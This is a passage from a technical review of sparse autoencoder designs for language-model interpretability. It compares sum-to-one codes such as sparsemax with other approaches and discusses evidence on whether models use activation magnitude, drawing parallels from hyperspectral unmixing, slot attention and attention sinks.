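| Sparsemax SAE | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The Sparsemax SAE has the lowest error at every size, and also on a second dataset, WikiText-103. But its error rises almost eightfold from 3,072 to 6,144 features, falls at 12,288, and then rises again, although a larger dictionary should normally reconstruct at least as well as a smaller one. TopK follows the same pattern. Wang and colleagues offer no explanation, but the training or evaluation may have differed between sizes. On WikiText-103, JumpReLU's error rises from 0.055 to 0.567 at the largest size, which could be a misplaced decimal point.

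They also replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions and measured the change in cross-entropy, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Some of the reported changes are positive and others are negative. If values closer to zero are better, the Sparsemax SAE has the best result in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is OpenWebText with 6,144 features, where its −1.516 is worse than JumpReLU's −1.300 and the gated design's −1.422. A change of that size is large, multiplying or dividing the model's perplexity by about 4.6 if the unit is the nat.

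The biggest gap in the text results is that Wang and colleagues don't report the average number of active features, though they give 24 for ImageNet. TopK used 32, and if the Sparsemax SAE activated many more than that on GPT-2, this alone could account for its lower error.

Outliers could be another factor, because GPT-2's activation at the first token is far longer than at other tokens and varies little. A very long input tends to put all the weight on one feature, so a sum-to-one dictionary could represent this activation with a single long atom. If Wang and colleagues pooled the error over all tokens before normalizing it, fitting this vector well would lower the score substantially. The smaller changes in cross-entropy suggest that the dictionary reconstructs ordinary tokens well too, at least at 3,072 and 12,288 features.

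### Eight dictionaries for OthelloGPT

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) controls sparsity more carefully. It compares eight kinds of dictionary on OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Each dictionary has 8,192 features, and the eight kinds include SpaDE and a new variant called CosineSpaDE. Hindupur and Ba also helped design SpaDE.

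CosineSpaDE scores each feature by the cosine between the input and the feature's prototype, then applies sparsemax. Its penalty weights each activation by one minus the cosine. Because cosine doesn't depend on length, the encoder's output doesn't depend on the input norm. This should lose little information in OthelloGPT, whose activations have a norm of about 23 at every position except the first, where it is about 300. Cao and colleagues rescale the activations before training, but they use a single constant for the whole dataset, so differences in norm between inputs remain.

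The cosine also limits how sparse the code can be, because there is no λ to enlarge the differences between scores. If the highest cosine is 0.3 and the sparsemax threshold is zero or above, no activation can exceed 0.3, so at least four features must be active for the total to reach one. CosineSpaDE activated between 16 and 183 features on average, whatever the weight of its penalty.

With default settings, the eight dictionaries activated from about 33 to 1,808 features. To make the comparison fairer, Cao and colleagues chose versions that activated between 184 and 260. They tested whether the codes could reveal illegal moves, using a detector that measures how much the code changes from one turn to the next and flags changes that are smaller than usual for that point in the game. They evaluated the detector by AUROC, the probability that it scores an illegal move higher than a legal one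 (0.5 for guessing).

The detector reached 0.681 on OthelloGPT's own activations and about 0.75 on the codes of the gated dictionary, which beat the other seven, including the sum-to-one designs SpaDE and CosineSpaDE. Several dictionaries did better than the raw activations, but Cao and colleagues show the remaining scores only in a chart, so there are no published figures for ranking the two sum-to-one designs. The results for reconstruction quality and for how well single features track the state of the board also appear only in charts. Among dictionaries that activate similar numbers of features, the F1 for rebuilding the whole board from labeled features ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

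The detector suits ReLU codes better than sum-to-one codes. In a ReLU code, a step can be long because features were replaced or because the same features grew. In a sum-to-one code, a step can only reflect weight moving between features, so if every activation would double without the constraint, the code might not change at all. The steps are also very short. Two codes with 200 equally weighted features each and none in common are only 0.1 apart. Cao and colleagues standardize the steps within each dictionary, which removes the difference in scale but can't restore information about overall activation size that the sum-to-one code leaves out.

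Even so, the gated dictionary's win is weak evidence against making feature activations sum to one. Cao and colleagues took the gated dictionary and four others from earlier work, all trained on raw model activations. They trained SpaDE, CosineSpaDE and BatchTopK themselves on rescaled model activations, and they caution that the two groups' codes are not on the same input scale.

### Varying the number of features without a fixed total

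Two other designs let the number of active features vary with the input but do not require the activations to sum to one. If they had the same advantages as the Sparsemax SAE, those advantages would probably not come from normalization.

SoftSAE uses a small network to predict k for each input. During training, a smooth version of TopK multiplies each ReLU activation by a selection weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to the predicted k. Toward the end of training, ordinary TopK replaces the smooth version. A penalty keeps the average k near a target. The sum constraint applies only to the selection weights, and the activations they multiply can be any size, so a feature can still become stronger without weakening the others.

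Stępień and colleagues checked whether the predicted k rises with image complexity. Images with text or several objects got high values, and single birds against plain backgrounds got low ones. Covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowered k, and blurring or filling in those parts more naturally lowered it further. These edits are stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues' two example images because they change the content of the same image.

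SoftSAE's benefits for reconstruction were negligible. On CLIP, with a target of 100 features, SoftSAE explained 90.6% of the variance, TopK 90.4% and BatchTopK 91.2%. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SoftSAE explained slightly less variance than TopK at all five sparsity levels. Its features were better in some respects. At four of the five levels, SoftSAE had less absorption than TopK, a common problem in which a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one has replaced it. Stępień and colleagues also removed the features most associated with one class and measured whether this harmed recognition of that class alone. With about 300 active features, SoftSAE scored 0.250 and TopK 0.174, but TopK scored higher at 80 and 160 features.

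In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) use the predicted complexity of the text to set how many features the dictionary keeps. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of passages from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation at the last token. The dictionary keeps more features when the predicted rating is higher, from 20 up to 320. AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other kinds of dictionary at similar sparsity, on models ranging from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

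These gains are hard to interpret because training was so short. Yao and colleagues used 250,000 activation vectors in batches of 2,048, which allows only about 122 updates. The other dictionaries had the same data, so the results may mainly show which design learns fastest at the start. Yao and colleagues also report the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the input's, which would be a useful measurement for sum-to-one dictionaries. It was above 0.89 in every layer they tested of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues don't report it for the Sparsemax SAE.

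The SoftSAE results and the Food101 comparison together suggest that adaptive sparsity improves some features but is unlikely to produce the Sparsemax SAE's large one-feature advantage by itself. They don't show that the fixed total produces it. Sparsemax also selects features differently, by comparing each score with all the others, and an SAE can select features this way without making their activations sum to one.

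An experimenter could do so by using sparsemax to select the active features and then passing their original scores to the decoder. The opposite change would keep the top k scores and divide them by their sum, which fixes the total but does not adapt the number of features. The table shows all four rules applied to two sets of scores.

| Rule | Scores (2, 1.5, 0.5) | Scores (2, 0.6, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
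| TopK, k = 2 | (2, 1.5, 0) | (2, 0.6, 0) |
| TopK divided by its sum | (0.57, 0.43, 0) | (0.77, 0.23, 0) |
| Sparsemax selection, original scores | (2, 1.5, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Neither hybrid appears to have been tested in a published dictionary. If a dictionary that selected features with sparsemax but kept their original scores matched the Sparsemax SAE's one-feature accuracy and monosemanticity, designers could have those benefits without losing the size of the activations.

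## Measurements of whether models use magnitude

Losing the size of an activation matters only if the network uses it. Researchers have tested this with dictionaries that have no sum-to-one rule and by editing activations directly. Some tests concern the input norm, which is the length of the whole activation vector, and others concern intensity, which is how strongly a single concept is present. A network could ignore the norm and still depend on intensity, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

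### What normalization removes

Transformers have an architectural reason to ignore the norm. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each sublayer (an attention or feedforward layer) reads this vector and adds its own output to it. In most modern models, a sublayer divides the vector by its length before reading it. The usual operation is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

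where d is the number of entries. A learned multiplier for each entry follows. Doubling x leaves the result unchanged.

Naihin and Stambler measured how much the direction and norm of activation vectors each affect Qwen3-8B's output, using 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts. For each pair, they swapped the directions of the two activation vectors while keeping the norms, then swapped the norms while keeping the directions. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping norms. Across the three layers they tested, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560.

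These ratios partly reflect the sizes of the edits. Swapping in another token's direction replaces nearly everything the vector represents, while swapping in its norm may change little because two ordinary tokens may have similar norms. A second test changed the norm more, multiplying it by factors from 0.5 to 5, and compared the effect with that of a random new direction. The ratio was only 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27.

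A large change in norm affects the output, especially in early layers. This is possible because the residual stream is not normalized. If x becomes 5x and a sublayer then adds u, the next sublayer receives the direction of 5x + u, in which u has a fifth of its original weight relative to x.

Dividing by the norm also doesn't necessarily remove intensity. If the messages about anger and French from the earlier example contained nothing else, normalization would make the first two identical. But if every activation vector also had a constant component of size 4 in a third, perpendicular direction, those two would still differ after normalization.

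| Message | Anger, French, constant | After dividing by the norm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 4 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.94 |
| Second | 3, 3, 4 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.69 |
| Third | 3, 1, 4 | 0.59, 0.20, 0.78 |

The ratios of anger to the constant are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, which preserve the tripling of anger and its independence from French. The constant serves the same purpose as the zero atom. A network with a constant component could respond to how angry a message is without using the input norm.

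### Scoring features by direction

If sublayers ignore the norm, a dictionary might do better to ignore it too. Naihin and Stambler let training decide how much the norm should count, using the score

zᵢ = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + bᵢ

where wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, x is measured from the decoder's constant vector, and training sets a, b and bᵢ. Leaving out the scale and bias, the anger scores for the original three messages would be 1, 3 and 3 with a = 1 (an inner product), and 0.71, 0.71 and 0.95 with a = 0 (direction alone). With a = 0.26, they would be 0.77, 1.03 and 1.28.

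The main dictionaries had 65,536 features and were trained with BatchTopK (k = 80) on layer 18 activations from 500 million tokens. The exponent a started at 0 and settled at 0.258 during training. When each feature had its own exponent, the exponents averaged 0.076 and none exceeded 0.5.

Naihin and Stambler tested how well individual features matched human concepts by finding the feature that best predicted a label and training a classifier on that feature alone. The eight datasets covered natural languages, programming languages, professions, product categories, news topics and sentiment. Accuracy averaged over three training runs was 0.667 with inner products, 0.808 with one shared exponent and 0.813 with an exponent per feature. The table shows a single run of each, and a version that removes the norm before encoding and restores it after decoding.

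| Encoder | Variance explained | Single-feature accuracy | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.770 | 0.667 | 0.915 |
| One learned exponent | 0.769 | 0.800 | 0.924 |
| An exponent per feature | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| Norm removed, then restored | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.795 |

Much of the improvement came from features that the inner-product dictionary never learned. Naihin and Stambler matched 8,661 features between the inner-product dictionary and the one with an exponent per feature. When they used only these features, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. In the inner-product dictionary, 86% of the unmatched features' activations were on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms.

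Changing the score after training also affected accuracy. In shorter runs, switching a dictionary trained with inner-product scores to cosine-based scores raised its accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, while switching a cosine-trained dictionary to inner-product scores lowered it from 0.766 to 0.698. This is probably because the norm varies between tokens for reasons unrelated to the labels, so reducing its influence makes a feature's activations easier to compare across inputs.

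### Where the norm still mattered

Other results from the same study support keeping the norm. When the encoder used the cosine alone, the dictionary explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features never activated. Adding a learned scale shared by all inputs raised the variance explained to 45%, but 76% of features still never activated.

These were short runs at layer 27, where activation vectors are typically about 407 long. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so 80 active features with atoms of length 1 can produce a vector of length at most about 80. Versions that restored the norm after decoding explained about 55% of the variance in similar runs, with no dead features. The collapse therefore happened because the decoder's outputs were too short, and it is weak evidence about whether the language model uses the norm.

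The drop in sentiment accuracy is harder to explain away. Accuracy fell from 0.915 with inner products to 0.795 when the code left out the norm, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that magnitude carries information about sentiment. A little of this information seems to be enough, since the dictionary with one shared exponent scored 0.924. These figures come from single runs. They also concern the norm of the whole vector, and nobody checked whether strongly worded reviews have longer vectors than mild ones.

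The advantage of cosine also depended on the layer and the model. Naihin and Stambler removed each feature's direction from the activations and checked whether the cosine or the inner product better predicted how much the output changed. Cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Among tokens with similar norms, it was better for only 40% to 70% of features. In Pythia-2.8B, which uses an older form of normalization called LayerNorm, the share of features for which cosine was better fell with depth from 100% to 40%.

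The small exponents might have grown with longer training. They started at zero in every run, and at layer 27 the mean per-feature exponent was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million.

### Why cosine scores do not justify a fixed total

Sublayers read normalized vectors, but the decoder has to reproduce the unnormalized ones, so the learned exponent is a compromise between choosing features by direction and giving the decoder enough magnitude. Training on the error after normalization instead gave an exponent of about −0.4. The value of 0.26 therefore depends on the reconstruction target and doesn't measure how much Qwen3-8B uses the norm.

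Cosine scores also have no fixed total. An input that points along one feature gives that feature a cosine of 1. An equal mixture of four perpendicular features gives each a cosine of 0.5, for a total of 2. A stronger French feature lowers the cosine for anger, but unlike sparsemax, cosine scoring does not subtract a threshold from the features that stay active.

The version that restores the norm comes closest to testing a fixed total. Its reconstruction is

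x̂ = ‖x − c‖ · Df / ‖Df‖ + c

Multiplying the whole code f by a constant doesn't change the reconstruction, because the formula divides by the length of Df. The dictionary would therefore still explain 76.7% of the variance if each finished code were divided by its sum, nearly as much as the ordinary dictionary explains. This is good evidence that plain proportions plus a stored norm can reconstruct activations well, but it doesn't extend to sparsemax, which changes the proportions. Dividing by the sum would also change how inputs rank on each feature, so the accuracy of 0.783 might not hold.

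### Dictionaries with on/off features

A stricter test of whether models use intensity is to remove it from the code. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) motivates this test by arguing that knowing when a feature activates is a full explanation only if one can also explain how strongly it activates, or show that the strength doesn't matter.

An on/off code in which exactly k features have a value of 1 can be converted to a sum-to-one code. Dividing the code by k and making every atom k times longer gives each active feature an equal share and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Sum-to-one codes also allow unequal shares, so in principle they could reconstruct the activations at least as well as these on/off codes.

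Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built such codes into the network. They replaced the output of each attention head or feedforward layer with the sum of the k learned vectors closest to it by cosine similarity, each with a weight of one, and then fine-tuned the whole network. A 410-million-parameter language model had a loss of 2.41 on WikiText-103 without codebooks. With codebooks on its attention heads, the loss was 2.55 for k = 64 and 2.74 for k = 8. The loss for k = 8 was about the same as that of a 160-million-parameter model, which was 2.72.

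So a network can learn to work with on/off codes with a moderate loss in performance, but it may still have used graded activations before fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments that kept the language model's weights fixed, Tamkin and colleagues got much worse results. The codebook can also preserve intensity by giving weak and strong anger different vectors, or by using more vectors for stronger anger. A small loss therefore shows that the restriction does little harm to performance on the data tested, but it doesn't show that intensity is unimportant.

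In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) left the language model unchanged but set every positive dictionary activation to one after applying TopK. Most of their dictionaries were transcoders, which predict a feedforward layer's output from its input. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the binary dictionaries increased next-token loss more than ordinary ones did, so the activation magnitudes carried information that the model could use.

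Binary features were easier to describe on average. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a classifier used the description to predict where the feature was active. But the binary dictionaries also contained features that were active on a large share of tokens, in one case more than half, and these were hard to interpret. No feature in the ordinary dictionary used for comparison was active on more than 10% of the data. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they activated, the binary dictionaries were often less interpretable. They suspect that information from weak activations had moved into the frequent features, and they advise against binary dictionaries for most purposes.

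In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, binary features had better interpretability scores even after weighting (0.801 against 0.658 on one test and 0.702 against 0.670 on another). They also did better in probing on the smaller model at three of the four layers. Probing labels record only whether a concept is present, so binary features may lose little there by leaving out intensity.

*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction error between its binary dictionaries and ordinary ones. It also reports fewer features that activate very often, the opposite of what Quirke and colleagues saw. The binary autoencoder's training objective includes an entropy term computed over each batch, which may explain the difference. The harm from removing intensity therefore seems to depend on how training encourages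 sparsity.

Retrained dictionaries can always move intensity into other features. The experiment in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* leaves less room for this because it changes activations inside the network's own circuits. The networks were trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. For each simple task, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark, researchers found the small part of the network that solved it. They then restricted every activation in that circuit to two learned values and measured the loss on the task.

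Many circuits still worked when activations were limited to two values, although the results were noisy. Some activations seemed to need more than two. One had separate levels for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Others, in the attention layers, grew continuously through the text so that recent tokens received more attention. Two values probably looked more adequate than they are in general, because most of the tasks ask the model to choose between two continuations.

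### Does a stronger activation mean more of the concept?

Quirke and colleagues examined one feature of an ordinary transcoder. It responded to Python docstrings throughout the top 70% of its activation range and, at lower activations, to many kinds of text, much of it unrelated to code. Its activation therefore indicated how well the input fitted the concept rather than the concept's intensity, since a docstring that activates the feature more isn't a stronger example of documentation. Weak activations can also come from overlap with other features' directions.

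A better test varies the strength of a concept and holds everything else constant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that represent emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment Anthropic describes, a user tells the model how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector activates more strongly just before the model's response, and the "calm" vector activates less strongly.

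The prompts differ only in the dose, so the dose must cause the change in activation. The vectors don't come from a sum-to-one code, so "calm" can't have fallen simply because "afraid" rose and the total was fixed. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the exact level of "afraid" to write its answer, and even a perfect match with people's ratings of fear wouldn't show that. To show it, one would have to change the level and observe a graded change in behavior.

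### Activation levels that distinguish concepts

A feature can respond to several concepts and still tell them apart by its level. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, looked for this in JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. For each feature, they estimated the distribution of activations on each class in a dataset, such as news about sports, business, science or world affairs. They then measured how different the k distributions were:

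separability = √[(H(mixture) − average H(class)) / log₂ k]

H is the entropy, and the mixture gives every class equal weight. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

On the news data, Gemma-2-2B's neurons had an average separability of 0.366, compared with 0.650 for a dictionary with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. A feature that is active for only one class automatically scores 1, so these averages reflect more than differences in activation level. Plots of individual features give clearer evidence about levels. Some features shared by several classes had nearly separate activation ranges for each class, while others had ranges that overlapped completely.

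A bigger or sparser dictionary didn't always separate classes better. In a 2025 version of the paper, Fereidouni and colleagues also tested datasets of film reviews labeled positive or negative. On one, separability rose from 0.183 for neurons to 0.386 for the smaller dictionary, but only to 0.219 for the larger one.

To show that the levels are useful, Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make the model worse at recognizing one class without affecting the others. Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target class and reduces the activation by that proportion. For example, if the target is business news and an activation is three times as likely under business news as under sports news, and impossible under the other two classes, the probability is 0.75 and the method leaves a quarter of the activation. Values far from the target class's usual range stay unchanged.

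This partial suppression worked better on dictionary features than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while setting the relevant features to zero worked better on dictionary features in only 19 of 40. The probability-based method also harmed general language modeling the least of all the methods compared. The results show that activation levels contain information about which class is present and that an edit can use it, but not that the model normally distinguishes the classes by those levels. Because the labels are categories, the experiments also can't show whether a higher level means more of anything.

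In a sum-to-one dictionary, the range of a feature's activations within each class would also depend on what else was in the text. This could make the ranges overlap more often, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### When magnitude is the content

In some small recurrent networks, magnitude carries information that direction does not. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols, one at a time, and repeat them in order. The networks store the whole sequence in a single vector.

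The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred, and encoded its position in the magnitude along that direction. In a simplified version, "ab" becomes a + 0.1b, and "ba" becomes b + 0.1a. The network outputs the largest component, removes it from the vector, and continues with the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

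Each test edited the network's stored vector to replace one symbol in the sequence with another. One kind of edit was based on the assumption that each position, or each pair of neighboring symbols, had its own set of directions. The onion edit subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both scaled to the magnitude for that position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

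| Edit | 48 entries in the vector | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Separate directions for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

In the 64-entry network, replacing the learned position scaling with a fixed rule reduced the onion edit's accuracy to 21%. The edit provides causal evidence because changing a symbol at a particular magnitude changed the output at the corresponding position. But the edit also worked on larger networks that have separate directions for positions, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network relies on magnitude. The conclusion that the smallest networks do so also depends on the failure of the other edits.

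Applying different codes to the simplified version shows what each would lose.

| Sequence | Size of a, size of b | On/off code | Plain proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.09 |
| ba | 0.1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.09, 0.91 |
| a | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| aa | 1.1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The on/off code loses the order of the symbols. Proportions keep the order, but "a" and "aa" have the same proportions because they differ only in absolute size. Storing the input norm would solve that problem here. Sparsemax loses more than plain proportions do. If "abc" gives scores of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, its sparsemax code is (0.95, 0.05, 0), which omits the third symbol.

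Csordás and colleagues attribute onion representations to a shortage of space. Giving each of their 30 symbols a separate direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions, while an onion representation needs only 30. They didn't look for onion representations in transformers, but they think such representations could occur there because a large language model also has to fit a huge number of features into a comparatively small vector.

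## Results from other systems that normalize to one

No published comparison appears to isolate the effect of making a dictionary's activations sum to one. In other systems, researchers have removed or worked around the same constraint and measured the difference. How well their results apply to dictionaries depends on which quantities share the total and whether the total corresponds to anything real.

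### Brightness in hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral camera measures how strongly each spot on the ground reflects light at a hundred or more wavelengths. One pixel of a satellite image can be 30 meters across, so it often contains several materials. Unmixing means estimating what fraction of the pixel each material covers. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, give the example of a pixel that is 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree.

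The standard model treats a pixel's spectrum as the average of the pure materials' spectra, weighted by the fraction of the ground each material covers. These fractions sum to one because the materials together cover all of the ground in the pixel. A sum-to-one decoder uses the same formula, with atoms in place of pure spectra.

The model fails when the lighting varies. Shade or a slope can darken a pixel without changing what it contains, roughly multiplying the whole spectrum by one number. Suppose trees have the spectrum (0.2, 0.8) and water has (0.1, 0.1) at two wavelengths. A pixel of pure tree in half the light measures (0.1, 0.4). The closest weighted average of the two spectra is 42% tree and 58% water, because adding water is the only way to make the average darker.

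Sumanasekara, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Preprocessing Algorithm Leveraging Geometric Modeling for Scale Correction in Hyperspectral Images*, measured this error. They applied brightness factors with a standard deviation of 0.3 to synthetic images, then ran eleven unmixing methods with and without a correction. The correction estimates the plane on which evenly lit pixels would lie and rescales each pixel to lie on it. For the method in the tree example, which finds the closest weighted average, the correction reduced the error in the fractions from 0.207 to 0.007 on one synthetic image and from 0.250 to 0.083 on a real urban scene. Across two real scenes, it helped in 21 of 22 cases. Without the correction, the brightness pattern was often visible in the maps of estimated materials.

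Another remedy is to add brightness to the model. The scaled linear mixing model is

x = s Σ aₖeₖ

where s is the pixel's brightness, aₖ is the fraction of material k and eₖ is its spectrum. To fit it, researchers drop the sum-to-one rule and find the best non-negative weights. The sum of the weights is the brightness, and dividing by it gives the fractions. In the example, the weights are 0.5 for tree and 0 for water, so the pixel is 100% tree at half brightness.

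In *A Two-step Linear Mixing Model for Unmixing under Hyperspectral Variability*, Haijen, Koirala and colleagues (2025) compared enforcing the sum-to-one rule during the fit with dividing by the total afterwards. They used two synthetic images of asphalt, brick and cardboard, with scale factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing afterwards reduced the error from 0.219 to 0.092 on one image and from 0.151 to 0.074 on the other.

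The extended linear mixing model, which *An Augmented Linear Mixing Model to Address Spectral Variability for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2018) credits to Drumetz and colleagues, gives every material its own scale factor in every pixel. This is more realistic, since a slope can affect materials differently, but it is hard to fit. The spectrum depends only on the product of a material's scale and its fraction, so a large, dim patch has the same spectrum as a small, bright one. When Haijen and colleagues started the fit from equal fractions, the model's error on the first image was 0.260, worse than with no scale factor. Their compromise uses one factor per material for the whole image and one per pixel. It reduced the error to 0.014 on the first image, which they had generated with the same kinds of factors, and to 0.069 on the second, where every material in every pixel had its own factor.

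In this remedy, unmixing researchers divide the weights by their total because they want to measure areas and regard brightness as a nuisance. An interpretability researcher who wants the intensity of a concept could skip the division and keep the weights, which are an ordinary non-negative code.

That step is easier in unmixing than in a dictionary. A scene with five materials and 200 wavelengths usually has only one best set of weights, even without the sum-to-one rule. A dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so many non-negative codes can reconstruct an input equally well, and training needs a penalty or a limit on active features to choose among them. Dividing by the total is also always possible in unmixing because every pixel contains at least one material, as *Spectral Variability Aware Blind Hyperspectral Image Unmixing Based on Convex Geometry* (2019) notes. A dictionary may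 have no feature for what an input contains, in which case the total could be zero.

Some unmixing methods are autoencoders whose codes have a fixed total. In *nnAEU* (Dabier, Kervazo and colleagues, 2026), the encoder ends in a softmax over materials, and the decoder's weights are the pure spectra. Part of the training loss is the angle between the input and the reconstruction, which doesn't depend on brightness. On an urban scene, the normalized squared error in the fractions was 0.149, compared with 1.293 for a conventional method that finds the closest weighted average. We can't attribute the whole improvement to the angle loss, because the network also adjusts the pure spectra during training and takes neighboring pixels into account. A softmax encoder can evidently estimate fractions well under uneven lighting, but its code has no entry for brightness.

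Sumanasekara and colleagues explain that training on the angle alone would create a different problem. If the decoder's tree spectrum is twice as long as it should be, weights of one-third tree and two-thirds soil give the same direction as a pixel that is half tree and half soil, so the angle is zero even though the fractions are wrong. The shares in a dictionary trained only to match directions could be just as arbitrary.

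### Slots that compete for parts of an image

Slot attention divides an image into objects without using labels. The network represents the image as a set of patches and keeps a smaller set of vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. For each patch, a softmax over the slots gives them weights that sum to one, so more weight for one slot leaves less for the others. The network then uses these weights to update each slot from the patches, and repeats the process a few times.

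The original design gives each slot the weighted mean of its patches. Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, compared this with a weighted sum:

mean: uₖ = Σₙ γₙₖvₙ / Σₙ γₙₖ

sum: uₖ = (1/N) Σₙ γₙₖvₙ

γₙₖ is the weight of patch n in slot k, vₙ is the patch's vector and N is the number of patches. The weighted mean discards Σₙ γₙₖ, which measures how much of the image the slot holds. A slot with 500 identical patches of sky gets the same update as a slot with five of them. If every patch has a weight of only 0.001 in a slot, the slot still gets the average of the whole image, without being scaled down.

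Krimmel and colleagues prove that if the number of slots can vary, no formula can recover a slot's share of the patches from the mean. The share can almost always be recovered from the sum, because an earlier normalization step normally gives all the patch vectors the same component along some direction. The sum's component along that direction can then be used to calculate the total weight.

The lost information mattered when the number of objects grew. Krimmel and colleagues trained models with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then tested them with 24 slots on scenes of up to 23. On a measure of how well the slots separated the objects, where 1 is perfect, models using the mean scored 0.741 and those using the sum scored 0.797. Models using a sum rescaled with statistics from the training batches scored 0.809. A variant that applied layer normalization to each slot's sum, which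 also discards the total, scored 0.742. The missing total is therefore a likely cause of the lower scores.

But when the score included the background, no variant was consistently best. Training was also less reliable with the sums than with the mean. In one experiment on simple shapes, two of five runs with each kind of sum divided the image into regions instead of objects, which never happened with the mean. Krimmel and colleagues left those runs out of their analysis.

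All the variants kept the softmax over slots, which is the part that resembles a sum-to-one code, so the results don't count against competition itself. They show that components can compete while the system still passes on how much each one holds. A dictionary could similarly use sparsemax to select features and then give the decoder their original scores. The results also suggest testing dictionaries outside their training conditions. On the simple shapes, the mean got worse only when the model had more than nine slots, so a test with the original seven would not have revealed the problem.

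### Attention sinks

An attention head averages the value vectors of the current and earlier tokens, using softmax weights that sum to one. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, criticized this design for confining the output to the convex hull of the value vectors. Evidence about attention is especially relevant to the Sparsemax SAE, which borrows this structure.

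An attention head that puts its weight on opening brackets has to put it somewhere else when the text has none. In trained language models, the weight often goes to the first token, whatever that token is, which researchers call an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) counts a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its weight on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one. The first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so putting weight there adds little to the output.

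Gu and colleagues trained small language models (about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings) with different kinds of attention to test whether forcing attention weights to sum to one causes attention sinks.

| Attention weights | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, no fixed total | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 30.24% | 3.74 |
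| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the weights sum to one, so this comparison isolates the effect of the constraint better than any experiment on dictionaries has. The fixed total produced attention sinks but barely affected the loss. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the unnormalized sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10.

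*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task that depends on a trigger token, a softmax model with low loss must have a strong sink at every non-trigger position. In the paper's experiment, softmax attention put nearly all its weight on the first token at those positions. ReLU attention put almost no weight on the first token and solved the task about as well.

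The extra key in the last row of the table can absorb spare attention weight. It became a sink in 73.34% of heads, and the first token stopped being one. Gu and colleagues then replaced the key's zero value with fixed vectors of increasing length. With a vector of length 20, the extra key was a sink in only 1.51% of heads, and the first token was a sink in 25.88%. The heads evidently required a key that could take weight without changing the output much.

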